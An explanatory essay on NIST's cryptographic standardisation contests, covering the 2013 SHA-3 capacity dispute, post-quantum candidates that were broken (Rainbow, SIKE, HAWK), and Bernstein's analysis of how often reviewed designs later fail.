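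A September 24 post by Joseph Lorenzo Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, brought the SHA-3 plan to a wider public. Hall objected that NIST was making large changes to a design that had won a five-year contest, and that the result would be no stronger than SHA-2. He also saw little need for a faster hash function, since most uses in secure communication involve short inputs. He wrote that NIST could not have known in August how its plan would look in September, but that it now had to consider its reputation. Four days later, Slashdot's *Did NIST Cripple SHA-3?* (2013) quoted the cryptographer Marsh Ray on a "huge reduction in the internal strength of Keccak".

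Hall made two mistakes that others repeated. He wrote that the security levels had dropped from 224, 256, 384 and 512 bits to 128 and 256. The first four figures are the submitted functions' levels against preimages. Their levels against collisions ranged from 112 to 256 bits, and the plan lowered none of these collision levels. He also believed that NIST had altered the algorithm's internals, perhaps so much that the contest's cryptanalysis no longer applied. The designers answered in Keccak Team's *Yes, this is Keccak!* (2013) with a test anyone could run. The reference program they had published in January 2011 would reproduce the outputs of NIST's proposed functions, which would be impossible if NIST had changed the internals.

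On October 1, Bruce Schneier, whose own entry Skein had lost in the final, argued in *Will Keccak = SHA-3?* (Schneier, 2013) that NIST now had to standardise Keccak exactly as submitted, or risk a standard that nobody would use unless forced to. Four days later he withdrew his claim that NIST had made internal changes to the algorithm. He added that he did not believe the NSA had suggested NIST's plan, and that he thought the plan gave a better balance of security and speed. He still opposed it, because he thought that people who distrusted the NSA would distrust the result.

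### Would a lower capacity have helped an attacker?

The defenders' main argument was that 2^128 operations are already out of reach. On October 14, Kelsey, speaking only for himself, argued that an attacker who can't do that much work gains nothing from a capacity of 256 instead of 512. The designers' proof supports him for general attacks. It shows that with a capacity of 256, the attacker's advantage is at most 2^−57 after 2^100 uses of the permutation.

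The higher preimage levels also exceed the security that the rest of a system can provide. Dukhovni (2013), in *NIST about to weaken SHA3?*, asked who needs 256 bits of preimage security alongside ciphers that provide 128. He regarded SHA-256's high preimage level as a by-product of how older hash functions work, since its designers had needed only 128 bits of collision resistance. The 512-bit level is even harder to justify. By the Keccak designers' figures, an RSA key needs 15,360 bits to match even a 256-bit security level, and no standard public-key scheme had parameters to match 512.

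Some critics replied that 128-bit security might be weaker in practice, because attackers often have many targets. Suppose that 2^40 people encrypt the same known message, each with a different AES-128 key. An attacker who needs only one of the keys, no matter which, can find it in about 2^88 trials instead of 2^128. *On 128-bit security* (Keccak Team, 2013) explains why a sponge behaves differently. Extra targets speed up blind search, but they don't lower the 2^(*c*/2) limit set by the capacity. With 2^64 target fingerprints of 256 bits each, blind search still takes 2^192 operations, far more than 2^128.

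Another objection was that surplus security protects against undiscovered attacks. The designers answered that Keccak gets this protection from its number of rounds, and that analysts had broken only four or five of the 24. That describes the design correctly, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the proof covers only general attacks. Lowering the capacity from 512 to 256 bits lets an attacker set 256 more bits of the state directly, and an attack that exploits the permutation's structure might use them.

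Nobody in the dispute turned that possibility into an attack. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who commented under Schneier's post, observed that no one had described a likely situation in which the lower preimage security would matter. He was still torn, because NIST had published many algorithms aimed at the 2^256 level, which had little point if that level was unnecessary. The defenders had the better technical case, because the plan gave up security that no foreseeable attacker could have tested in return for a moderate gain in speed for the 256-bit function and a large one for the 512-bit function.

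### The changed padding

NIST also planned to add a few fixed bits to the end of every message before hashing it. It had announced this plan in March, but after the September reports the plan looked suspicious too. One commenter on Schneier's blog pointed out that attackers had exploited poor padding to defeat SSL, the protocol that then protected web connections. The commenter wanted a thorough review of the new scheme.

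The extra bits make the outputs of different functions unrelated. In the original submission, each of the four functions had its own capacity, which was enough to do this. Under NIST's plan, the 224-bit and 256-bit functions would have shared a capacity, so unless their extra bits differed, a file's 224-bit fingerprint would have been the first 224 bits of its 256-bit fingerprint. The extra bits also allow for tree hashing, in which a computer hashes pieces of a long file in parallel and then combines the results.

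The designers, who had devised the scheme, gave a short argument that it is safe. The new function adds a few bits to the message and then applies the old function. Any two messages that collide under the new function therefore also collide under the old one once those bits are added, and the same holds for preimages. The change can only reduce the attacker's choice of inputs. This is a stronger answer than the one about capacity, because it does not depend on how much computation an attacker can do.

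### Altering the winner

The procedural complaint holds even if the lower capacity was harmless. The proposed 256-bit function would have missed the call's preimage target by 128 bits, whereas the finalist JH had missed its own target only slightly. Entrants had designed their functions to meet the call, and Green asked Schneier whether he would have designed Skein differently under other requirements.

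According to Ladd (2015), in *SHA-3 FIPS-202*, NIST had eliminated Bernstein's CubeHash because its preimage security was too low. A participant in the thread *NIST about to weaken SHA3?* recalled that Bernstein had deliberately given CubeHash the same balance between collision and preimage security that NIST now wanted for Keccak. If Ladd is right, NIST was about to exempt Keccak from a requirement that had eliminated CubeHash. Keccak would probably have won under the looser requirement too, since NIST chose it for its hardware speed and its difference from SHA-2, and a lower capacity would only have made it faster. But that likelihood gives the designer of an eliminated entry little reason to accept the result.

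NIST was within its rules, because the call allowed it to choose a different security setting after consulting the designers, which it had done. The capacity had also been adjustable from the start. The submission had mentioned 256 as an option that would run 31% faster than the default of 576 for variable-length outputs. Fairbrother (2013), in *Sha3*, objected that if Keccak is a method for making hash functions, some very strong and others far too weak, then the contest had not settled which function would become the standard. He thought NIST should use a competition to choose a hash function but was using it to create one.

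Both sides cited the AES contest as a precedent. Nicholas Weaver, another commenter on Schneier's post, thought that people trusted AES partly because NIST had adopted Rijndael unmodified. The Keccak designers replied that AES, too, covers only some of the versions in the Rijndael family. Weaver's comparison is closer, because NIST kept the Rijndael versions that its reviewers had spent two rounds of the contest attacking, and it refused to change the number of rounds in the cipher. Keccak's submission included a 256-bit capacity, but none of the four functions that the designers had offered to meet NIST's call used it.

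Hall raised the practical difficulty that if a changed winner needs fresh cryptanalysis, the organiser can't easily get it, because the teams that did the work during the contest have moved on. NIST's experience supports this. Kelsey (2013), in *Sha3*, pointed out on September 30 that NIST had been presenting its plans in public for six months, and he later wrote that it had received almost no feedback for most of that time. Few people paid attention to the plans until the news about the NSA gave them a reason to.

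Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn, a co-author of the rival function BLAKE2, accepted nearly everything NIST said but still advised against reducing SHA-3's capacity. In *my comment to NIST about reducing capacity in SHA-3* (2013), he saw no secret agenda and said he would trust a 256-bit capacity himself. But a standard also has to convince people who can't judge the mathematics, and he doubted that NIST could persuade them there was no backdoor. He suggested standardising the version closest to what reviewers had studied and offering faster ones separately.

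### How NIST backed down

On September 30, before NIST changed its plan, Keccak's designers wrote to the agency's mailing list that the plan was technically fine but that they now favoured a different one "to improve public acceptance". This would give all four hash functions a capacity of 512 bits. The 256-bit function would return to its submitted form, while the 512-bit function would keep the lower preimage security and extra speed of the existing plan.

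NIST could not respond officially because the US government shut down the next day for lack of funding and sent its staff home. In his personal message of October 14, Kelsey described the feedback of the previous three weeks as overwhelming. He found the technical objections unconvincing but saw "pretty much zero chance" that NIST would issue a standard that made most cryptographers uncomfortable.

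On November 1, after the shutdown had ended, Kelsey sent the mailing list an email that NIST's *SHA-3 Standardization* lists as "Moving Forward with SHA3". Christian Heimes relayed the news to developers of the Python programming language in *The new SHA-3 is the old SHA-3* (2013), telling them that NIST intended to restore all four original capacities. He had been prepared to remove SHA-3 from Python's next release but could now leave it in.

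NIST published the draft standard, FIPS 202, in May 2014 and allowed 90 days for comments. NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 202, SHA-3 Standard* (2015) reports that only seven people and organisations commented, and none opposed the draft. Two of them wanted NIST to reorganise the document around Keccak's more general components, to make later extensions easier. NIST refused, partly because this would make the standard look less like the winner of the contest, although a year earlier it had been willing to change the winner's security levels for speed.

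### What the final standard contains

NIST's *SHA-3 Standard* (2015) includes the four hash functions the critics wanted, with capacities of 448, 512, 768 and 1024 bits. It keeps the added endings, so the functions differ slightly from the submission. It also includes two functions with output of any length, SHAKE128 and SHAKE256, with capacities of 256 and 512 bits. Kelsey's August slides had called them SHAKE256 and SHAKE512, after their capacities, and NIST renamed them after their security levels.

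Most of the disputed plan therefore stayed in the standard as the SHAKE functions. A program that reads 256 bits of output from SHAKE128 gets 128 bits of security against both collisions and preimages, at 1344 bits per call, as NIST had proposed for the 256-bit hash function. However, the standard does not approve the SHAKE functions as general replacements for a hash function, for a reason unrelated to capacity. A longer SHAKE output begins with the shorter one for the same message. If an attacker tricks one of two parties into deriving a 168-bit key while the other derives a 112-bit key, the two keys will share their first 112 bits, which is unsafe with some ciphers.

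Restoring the preimage levels made the fixed-length functions slower than planned, which is Bernstein's complaint about SHA-3. Krisztián Pintér, in the message Ladd was replying to, agreed in harsher terms and blamed a "crypto celebrity mob" for frightening NIST into keeping bad parameters. The complaint about speed is reasonable for the 512-bit function, since a long message takes 89% more calls than it would have under the plan. The slowdown for the 256-bit function is much smaller.

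Keccak's designers later made faster versions by cutting the number of rounds. Early in 2013 they had considered using 12 rounds instead of 24 to compete with BLAKE2, but Daemen recalled that they shelved the idea because it might have sent the wrong message during standardisation. In 2016, after FIPS 202 was published, they released KangarooTwelve, which has 12 rounds and a capacity of 256 bits and splits long files into pieces that can be hashed in parallel. TurboSHAKE followed in 2023, also with 12 rounds, but it doesn't split files. Halving the rounds roughly halves the work per call, a much larger gain than the 24% that NIST had sought for the 256-bit function. However, it reduces Keccak's security margin, while NIST's 2013 plan would have kept all 24 rounds.

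## What did the post-quantum contest catch, and when?

Nobody broke a finalist in the AES or SHA-3 contest before NIST picked a winner. In the post-quantum contest, attackers broke some candidates within days of seeing them, but Rainbow had become a finalist before anyone could recover its keys in practice, and researchers broke SIKE less than four weeks after NIST advanced it to a fourth round.

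### Why public-key schemes need replacing

When the contest opened, almost all public-key cryptography in use depended on the difficulty of factoring large numbers (RSA) or of a related problem on elliptic curves. The mathematician Peter Shor had shown in 1994 that a large quantum computer could solve both quickly. To factor a number *N*, his method uses the remainders left when the powers of another number are divided by *N*. These remainders repeat in a cycle, and the cycle's length can be used to find the factors. For example, the powers of 7, divided by 15, leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1 before the cycle starts again. The remainder halfway through is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. With larger numbers, these neighbours usually share a factor with *N*. RSA commonly uses 617-digit numbers. No known method on an ordinary computer can find the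 cycle for a number that size in a reasonable time, but a large quantum computer could.

Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to do this, but an eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic now and read it once such a machine exists. Replacing an algorithm everywhere has taken 10 to 20 years in the past, according to a NIST estimate reported in MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. NIST plans to discourage the old public-key schemes after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. Quantum computers threaten block ciphers and hash functions much less, so NIST is keeping the ones that offer at least 128 bits of security.

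Most candidates to replace the old schemes came from five families, each with its own hard problem:

- Lattices: find a very short step between points of a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions.
- Codes: remove random errors from a message without knowing the hidden structure of the error-correcting code.
- Hash functions: find an input that produces a given fingerprint. This family provides only signatures.
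- Multivariate equations: solve many quadratic equations in many unknowns at once.
- Isogenies: given two elliptic curves, find a map of a particular kind from one to the other.

### From 69 candidates to three standards

NIST accepted 69 candidates in December 2017. Attackers had broken about 20 of them by January 2019, when NIST cut the field to 26. In July 2020 it chose seven finalists and kept eight alternates, which it thought needed more study or suited narrower uses. The encryption finalists were the lattice schemes Kyber, NTRU and Saber and the code-based scheme Classic McEliece. The signature finalists were the lattice schemes Dilithium and Falcon and the multivariate scheme Rainbow.

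In July 2022 NIST selected Kyber for encryption and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for signatures. It kept four more encryption schemes for a fourth round: the code-based BIKE, HQC and Classic McEliece, and the isogeny scheme SIKE. In August 2024 it published Kyber as ML-KEM, Dilithium as ML-DSA and SPHINCS+ as SLH-DSA.

In March 2025 NIST added HQC as a backup to ML-KEM. It chose HQC over BIKE because it had a firmer estimate of how often HQC fails to decrypt a valid message, and attackers can use such failures to learn about the key. NIST had more confidence in the security of Classic McEliece, which is based on a 1978 scheme, but Classic McEliece's smallest public key is 261,120 bytes.

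HQC and Falcon are still unfinished. NIST expected in 2025 to publish the final HQC standard in 2027. In June 2026 the internet company Cloudflare expected a draft of Falcon's standard, FN-DSA, "imminently" (Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms*). At the end of November, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) still counted only ML-KEM and ML-DSA as NIST's structured-lattice standards. (CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a panel of 21 independent cryptographers.)

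### How long the broken candidates lasted

The table shows when some of the breaks came relative to the submission deadlines, which were November 2017 for the main contest and June 2023 for the later signature contest that included HAWK.

| Candidate | Family | Stage reached | Attack published | Time since deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HK17 | Octonions | First round | December 2017 | Under 1 month |
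| Guess Again | None of the five | First round | December 2017 | Under 1 month |
| LEDAcrypt | Codes | Second round | 2020 | Over 2 years |
| GeMSS | Multivariate | Third-round alternate | November 2020 | 3 years |
| Rainbow | Multivariate | Finalist | February 2022 | 4 years 3 months |
| SIKE | Isogenies | Fourth round | July 2022 | 4 years 8 months |
| HAWK | Lattices | Third round, signature contest | July 2026 | 3 years 2 months |

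HK17 had an algebraic flaw that a specialist could spot almost at once. It used octonions, an eight-dimensional number system in which the order of multiplication changes the result. The designers hid the secret in a high power of a polynomial in a public octonion *x*. But every octonion satisfies a quadratic equation, so any such expression reduces to *ax* + *b*, and an attacker only has to find a few ordinary numbers. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange published a working attack within a week of NIST posting the candidates. Lorenz Panny broke Guess Again in the same week.

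Public-key designs that rely on the order of multiplication, such as HK17, have what Bernstein calls a "terrible track record", and he considers whether organisers could reject them by type. Such a rule might remove weak designs that nobody has time to attack, but it would also remove any sound design that resembled them. He suggests testing rules like this against later breaks before trusting them.

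The late breaks matter more for judging the procedure. NIST chose Rijndael 28 months after the AES deadline. If it had ended the post-quantum contest that soon after its deadline, Rainbow and SIKE would both have been candidates with no known practical attack.

### Rainbow

Rainbow, which Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt published in 2005, is a layered version of an older signature scheme, Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV). A UOV public key is a list of quadratic equations. The document's fingerprint sets their right-hand sides, and a solution to them is the signature. The signer secretly builds the equations from two kinds of unknown, oil and vinegar, and never multiplies one oil unknown by another. To sign, the signer picks random values for the vinegar unknowns, which leaves linear equations in the oil unknowns that are easy to solve. The signer mixes all the unknowns together before publishing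 the equations, so nobody else can tell oil from vinegar. Rainbow does this in two layers, which makes keys and signatures smaller.

Ward Beullens, then at IBM Research in Zurich, found that the layers give the attacker a shortcut. The smallest version of Rainbow from the contest's second round has 64 equations in 96 unknowns. Someone who finds a single secret "oil" vector, which makes all 64 equations equal zero, can quickly work out the rest of the key. Beullens's attack finds one as follows:

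1. The attacker picks a vector at random and uses it to derive 64 linear equations from the public key.
2. With a chance of about one in 16, some secret oil vector satisfies all of these linear equations as well.
3. The attacker uses them to eliminate 64 of the 96 unknowns. This leaves 64 quadratic equations in only 32 unknowns, which a laptop can solve in a few hours.
4. If there is no solution, the attacker starts again with another random vector.

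The attack took an average of 53 hours on a laptop. The Rainbow team had already enlarged this version slightly for the third round, but not enough to restore its security.

Beullens had given a clear warning 16 months earlier, in October 2020, when he published attacks that cut the computation needed to recover a key for the smallest third-round version of Rainbow by a factor of about 2^20. He calculated that every version now fell short of NIST's minimum security requirement. A month later, a team including Ding broke GeMSS, the other multivariate signature scheme still in the contest. NIST nevertheless kept Rainbow among the finalists until the laptop attack. The 2020 attacks on Rainbow still required far too much computation to run, and larger parameters might have made up for the lost security.

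The attack depends on Rainbow's second layer, so it does not break the older and simpler UOV. NIST now lists Beullens as a designer of three candidates in the later signature contest: UOV, its descendant MAYO, and FAEST, which belongs to a different family.

### SIKE

SIKE grew out of SIDH, a key exchange that David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011. Each user starts from the same public elliptic curve, follows a secret chain of isogenies to another curve, and publishes that curve. Finding the chain from the two curves seems very hard. But to arrive at a shared key, each user must also publish where the secret chain sends two particular points of the starting curve. For eleven years, the scheme's security depended on the assumption that this extra information did not help an attacker.

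On July 30, 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium showed that the points SIKE publishes let an attacker recover the secret chain of steps between elliptic curves. Their attack recovers the chain piece by piece. The attacker guesses the next step and combines the guess with the published points to build a map from a pair of elliptic curves, treated as one two-dimensional object. If the guess is right, the map leads to an object that separates into two curves, which the attacker can detect. A wrong guess almost never produces such an object. In SIKE's smallest version, one user's chain has 137 steps with three choices at each, so guessing the whole chain at once would mean searching about 3^137 possibilities. Testing it in small pieces takes only a few hundred trials. The first program broke this version in about an hour on one processor core, and later refinements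 cut the time for even the largest version to 11 seconds.

The test relies on a theorem that the number theorist Ernst Kani published in 1997, in work on the geometry of curves unrelated to encryption. Few people who studied isogenies for cryptography knew it. Castryck and Decru had worked on cryptography with two-dimensional objects of this kind, so they were better placed than most to see its use. Jao said afterwards that cryptographers, himself included, do not understand a good deal of the deep mathematics already in print. A contest draws its attackers mainly from people who already read cryptography papers, and extra years of review help only if one of them knows the relevant mathematics.

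Researchers had also warned about the extra points. In 2017 Christophe Petit used them to break variants of SIDH in which one user's chain was much longer than the other's, and he and six colleagues extended the method in 2021. Neither attack worked against SIKE, which uses chains of similar length. When Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real web connections in 2019, they combined it with an ordinary elliptic-curve exchange, so the later break of SIKE did not by itself expose the traffic.

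SQIsign, an isogeny signature scheme still under review, does not publish such points. Its designers have since used Kani's theorem to make it faster.

### The second call for signatures

Two of the three signature schemes that NIST selected in 2022 use structured lattices. That year it asked for new signature schemes, mainly ones with different mathematical foundations (Smith, 2026, *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidates to Next Round of Standardization*). It also wanted shorter signatures and faster verification. It accepted 40 candidates in July 2023, and attackers broke several within weeks.

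Felicitas Hörmann and Wessel van Woerden used lattice methods to break FuLeeca, a code-based candidate. FuLeeca's signatures leaked a little information about the secret key, and the attack could recover the whole key in less than an hour from at most 175,000 signatures. Van Woerden belongs to the teams behind HAWK and SQIsign.

NIST sometimes kept a candidate weakened by an attack if its designers could repair it. In 2024 Beullens found better forgery attacks on the multivariate scheme SNOVA. For one parameter set, he could break about one public key in 143,000 within minutes. NIST still advanced SNOVA that October, and the designers revised it. But attackers have had less time to study a revised design, and in December 2025 Liu of NIST asked particularly for analysis of schemes that had changed significantly during the second round.

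When NIST cut the field from 14 to nine in May 2026, it dropped CROSS, LESS, Mirath, PERK and RYDE. In all five, the signer proves that he knows the solution to a puzzle without revealing it. NIST kept three other candidates that take the same general approach. MQOM uses quadratic equations, SDitH uses codes, and in FAEST the signer proves that he knows an AES key.

Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) explained NIST's reasons in its report IR 8610. They expected the multivariate schemes to need another round, and they were concerned that SQIsign, like HAWK, relies on relatively new security assumptions. John Mattsson inferred in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* that NIST would probably standardise a proof-based scheme such as MQOM or SDitH first. He also welcomed NIST's decision to require strong unforgeability from general-purpose schemes, which means an attacker must not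 be able to make even a second valid signature on a message someone has already signed.

Figures from Cloudflare show why NIST is still considering schemes based on relatively new mathematics. The last column gives signing time as a multiple of ML-DSA's.

| Scheme | Hard problem | Status | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | Elliptic curves | In use, but open to quantum attack | 32 | 64 | 0.15 |
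| ML-DSA-44 | Lattices | Standard | 1,312 | 2,420 | 1 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash functions | Standard | 32 | 7,856 | 14,000 |
| FN-DSA-512 | Lattices | Selected, unfinished | 897 | 666 | 3 |
| HAWK-512 | Lattices | Withdrawn | 1,024 | 555 | 0.25 |
| MAYO (version one) | Multivariate | Candidate | 1,420 | 454 | 2.1 |
| SQIsign I | Isogenies | Candidate | 65 | 148 | 300 |
| MQOM (fast version) | Multivariate, with a proof | Candidate | 60 | 3,280 | 8 |
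| FAEST (EM-128f) | AES, with a proof | Candidate | 32 | 5,060 | 4.2 |

### Attacks since May 2026

HAWK's designers had claimed that it met several security goals beyond resistance to forgery, including some for cases in which attackers register their own public key. Soon after HAWK entered the third round, Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, refuted that claim with specially built weak keys. HAWK's verification program accepted these keys because it barely checks a key beyond decoding it.

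The attack by Anthropic's model, which the company published in July, was far more serious. HAWK's private key is a hidden transformation between two descriptions of the same lattice. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows that an attacker can recover the key by finding shortest vectors in lattices of about half the original dimension, or 257 dimensions for HAWK-512. Straznickas and Weis estimate that the attack reduces the number of gates needed to recover a HAWK-512 key from 2^150 to 2^108, which is 35 bits below NIST's minimum. For HAWK-1024, the number falls from 2^288 to 2^182.

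HAWK-1024 would therefore still clear the minimum of 2^143, but at that size the scheme offers little advantage. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, a participant in NIST's forum pointed out that the combined key and signature of HAWK's largest version are about as big as those of the smallest version of ML-DSA. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the team withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement. Qtonicquantum also mentions a separate attack that another researcher developed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, using a different mathematical approach.

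HAWK's designers also had some warning. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, who is on the HAWK team, wrote the earlier proof that a symmetry of the lattice would open the way to an attack (The Hacker News, 2026). They said at the time that HAWK was not affected. Matthew Green stresses on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that the model invented no fundamentally new mathematics and mostly applied known tools more thoroughly. HAWK's reviewers had most of what they needed, unlike SIKE's attackers, who had to bring in a theorem from outside the field.

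In all three late breaks, published work had already identified the part of the design that failed. Such warnings are of limited use to an organiser, because researchers also find partial attacks on sound designs. A rule that rejected every candidate with a worrying partial result would probably have removed Kyber, whose lattice structure had concerned critics from the start. An organiser can still use these results to decide what its few attackers should work on.

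Some announced attacks also fail. In June 2026, Hiroki Furue, a designer of the candidate QR-UOV, and his colleagues withdrew the cost analysis from their post about attacking UOV and its variants, according to the index of NIST's *pqc-forum*. On July 31, Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum algorithms, circulated a draft of a quantum method that would have threatened lattice cryptography in general. Keyfactor reports that three other researchers proved about two weeks later that his approach could not work.

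A stronger result followed on November 30, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for the structured lattices behind ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FN-DSA. Designers give these lattices a repeating algebraic structure to make keys smaller and programs faster. The new algorithm exploits that structure, which the best practical attacks ignore. For a fixed number of repeating blocks of size *n*, the algorithm's running time grows roughly as *n* to a power proportional to log *n*, far more slowly than cryptographers had expected of any attack.

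The attack does not make the standards breakable today. The constants in its formula are enormous, and CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. If the constant in the exponent were 1, the formula would give only 2^64 steps for ML-KEM's block size of 256. ML-KEM and ML-DSA gain security by adding blocks of the same size, so the new growth rate does not describe how their larger versions scale. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises users to change nothing for now but says cryptographers should reassess the strength of all three schemes. NIST had made no statement by December 1.

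### Diversity as insurance

NIST chose schemes from several families to guard against discoveries like the November result, but if that result had been a practical attack, users would have had a better fallback for signatures than for encryption. For signatures, they could have switched to the hash-based SLH-DSA, though its signatures are much longer. For encryption, ML-KEM is the only finished post-quantum standard from the contest, and it already protects most of Cloudflare's traffic.

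One candidate, FrodoKEM, guarded against this risk by using lattices without the extra structure. NIST passed it over in 2022, largely because of its size and speed. Its smallest public key is 9,616 bytes, compared with 800 for Kyber-512. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or classical, and CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for their security. HQC comes from another family but also relies on repeating structure to keep its keys small, though nobody has shown that this weakens it. NIST twice chose a structured design over a larger, more conservative one: Kyber over FrodoKEM, then HQC over Classic McEliece. CIRG now urges NIST to standardise more diverse designs "even at some cost in efficiency".

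A count of candidates can also overstate their variety. The four multivariate schemes still under review are all based on Oil and Vinegar, so one good attack on UOV might weaken all of them.

Users can get some protection without waiting for NIST by combining two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. Executive Gov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report* notes that NIST permits hybrids of a conventional scheme and a post-quantum one, though these need more computing. This kind of hybrid protects against a flaw in the new scheme only until someone builds a large quantum computer. A pair of post-quantum schemes from different families would not have that limit.

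The world is still replacing its public-key cryptography, so Green thinks the new attacks have come at a good time, while new schemes can still be chosen accordingly. But encryption has already moved too far for that to be wholly true, and the timetable for signatures is tight. NIST expects the current round to last about two years, until 2028, and then has to draft standards. The most important US government systems have until the end of 2031 to adopt post-quantum signatures, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. Cloudflare does not expect any of the new signature schemes to be ready in time for its own migration and plans to use ML-DSA, so its encryption and signatures will both depend on structured lattices.

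## How often do designs fail after passing review?

Rainbow and SIKE show that a design can pass several rounds of public review and still fail, but two cases aren't enough to estimate a failure rate. Bernstein tried to measure one in his 2023 study of the post-quantum contest. By then, attackers had broken about a third of the designs that NIST advanced after the first round, a larger share than among the designs that were still unbroken when NIST dropped them. The winners of such contests have failed much less often, though there are few of them.

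### Counting the broken candidates

Bernstein studied all 69 candidates that NIST accepted in 2017. He chose a well-known pool, and selections that NIST and the attackers had actually made, because a researcher who can choose among many pools may keep looking until one gives a striking result. He assessed each candidate's original design with its smallest parameter set, ignoring later tweaks and software errors. He counted a design as broken if a published attack defeated its stated security goal with less work than NIST's minimum, the roughly 2^143 gates needed to find an AES-128 key. If the literature left doubt, he counted the design as unbroken.

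This last rule matters most for lattice schemes, because nobody agrees on how much the memory needed for attacks adds to their difficulty. Bernstein started from NIST's own allowance for memory and widened it slightly, which put the difficulty of attacking Kyber-512 between 2^150 and 2^210. He then scaled the range down for weaker schemes. He counted EMBLEM as broken because its range, 2^96 to 2^136, was entirely below the minimum. He counted NTRUEncrypt as unbroken because its range, 2^118 to 2^166, was not. He warns repeatedly that the true failure rates could be much higher than the known ones.

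These are his counts as of November 2023:

| Group | Candidates | Broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted candidates | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken and advanced by NIST | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken and dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

NIST's list of second-round candidates had 26 names, four of which were mergers. Bernstein replaces three of the mergers with the seven original designs they combined. He leaves out the fourth, Round5, and a repaired version of Picnic, because both were new designs that avoided known attacks on their predecessors.

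Judging designs by their 2017 versions probably understates the failure rate. Attackers broke revised versions of qTESLA and MQDSS but not the originals, and the attack on GeMSS worked far better against a revised version than against the original. Counting these three as failures would raise the figure for advanced candidates from 10 of 28 to 13 of 28, or 46%.

Bernstein compares his results with the optimistic guess that at least 90% of designs that survive a round of review are sound. If each design independently had a 10% chance of failing, 12 or more failures among 48 designs would occur about once in 450 trials, and 10 or more among 28 about once in 4,100.

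### Did NIST choose worse than chance?

The designs NIST advanced later failed more often than those it dropped, the opposite of what one would expect. To test whether this could be luck, Bernstein supposes that 28 of the 48 unbroken designs are picked at random, and that each of the 48 later fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the rest. He calculates the chance that at least 10 of the chosen 28 fail while no more than 12 of the 48 fail in total. That chance is at most 0.75% for any *p*, so he calls the difference statistically significant.

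This figure overstates the evidence because it includes the chance that no more than 12 designs fail in total, which doesn't depend on which designs NIST picked. A more common test takes the 12 failures as given and calculates the probability that 28 designs chosen at random would include at least 10 of them. That probability is about 4%, only just below the customary threshold of 5%.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, as Bernstein acknowledges. LAKE, LOCKER, Ouroboros-R and RQC all use error-correcting codes that measure errors by the rank of a matrix, and one improved attack broke all four in 2020. If they count as one design, 7 of NIST's 25 choices failed, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. One attack also broke both LEDA schemes, and a single paper broke both of the dropped designs. Depending on which of these pairs also count as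 one design, the probability is between 6% and 19%.

The study therefore does not show that NIST chose worse than at random, but it also provides no evidence that NIST could tell which of the unbroken designs would fail later.

### Speed, attention or variety

Bernstein suggests two explanations for the gap, if it is real. The first is that NIST gave speed more weight than security and that faster designs tend to be weaker. NIST said in a talk that it had dropped DualModeMS and the RSA-based designs as "too inefficient", though it did not explain the other 17 cuts. There is less evidence that faster designs tend to be weaker. The five ciphers that attackers broke early in the AES contest were among the slowest entries. And when NIST kept SIKE in 2022, it praised SIKE's small keys and messages, which are a different advantage from speed.

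The second explanation is that a design attracts more attackers once NIST has advanced it. The attack on GeMSS also applied to two related schemes, DualModeMS and Gui, but its discoverers worked out figures only for GeMSS, the one NIST had kept. If this happens often, weaknesses in the dropped designs may be undiscovered. If attackers broke six more of the 20 dropped designs and no more of the 28 that NIST advanced, the failure rate for all 48 would be 37.5%, and NIST's choices, at 36%, would look slightly better than average.

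However, many dropped designs had close relatives that stayed in the contest. QC-MDPC resembles BIKE, and Gravity-SPHINCS resembles SPHINCS+, so analysts who studied one also learned about the other. Bernstein proposes measuring how cryptanalysts spend their time and how this affects which attacks they find, but nobody seems to have done so.

His own tables suggest another explanation. NIST said that it wanted to "keep diversity, but reduce numbers". Of the 28 designs it advanced, 12 were lattice schemes, and by his count attackers have broken none of those and ten of the other 16. About half of the designs it dropped were also lattice schemes. NIST would have raised the failure rate of its list by thinning out the crowded lattice family and keeping less familiar designs, even if it misjudged no particular candidate. This is reasonable for a first cut, when the organiser is deciding what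 to study further. Researchers broke all ten before NIST published any post-quantum standard from the contest.

### The author's interests

Bernstein has a stake in how people see this contest. He helped design Classic McEliece, NTRU Prime and SPHINCS+, of which NIST selected only SPHINCS+. He has also sued for NIST's records under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2025 he asked the agency to correct a published figure that, according to NIST's summary of his request, understated Classic McEliece's speed by a factor of about four (NIST, 2025). NIST denied the request that August, and he appealed five days later (NIST, 2025).

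Bernstein also uses the study in other disputes. *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus* (Bernstein, 2026) cites the 48%, 25% and 36% figures to object to a plan for web connections to rely on ML-KEM without an additional elliptic-curve layer.

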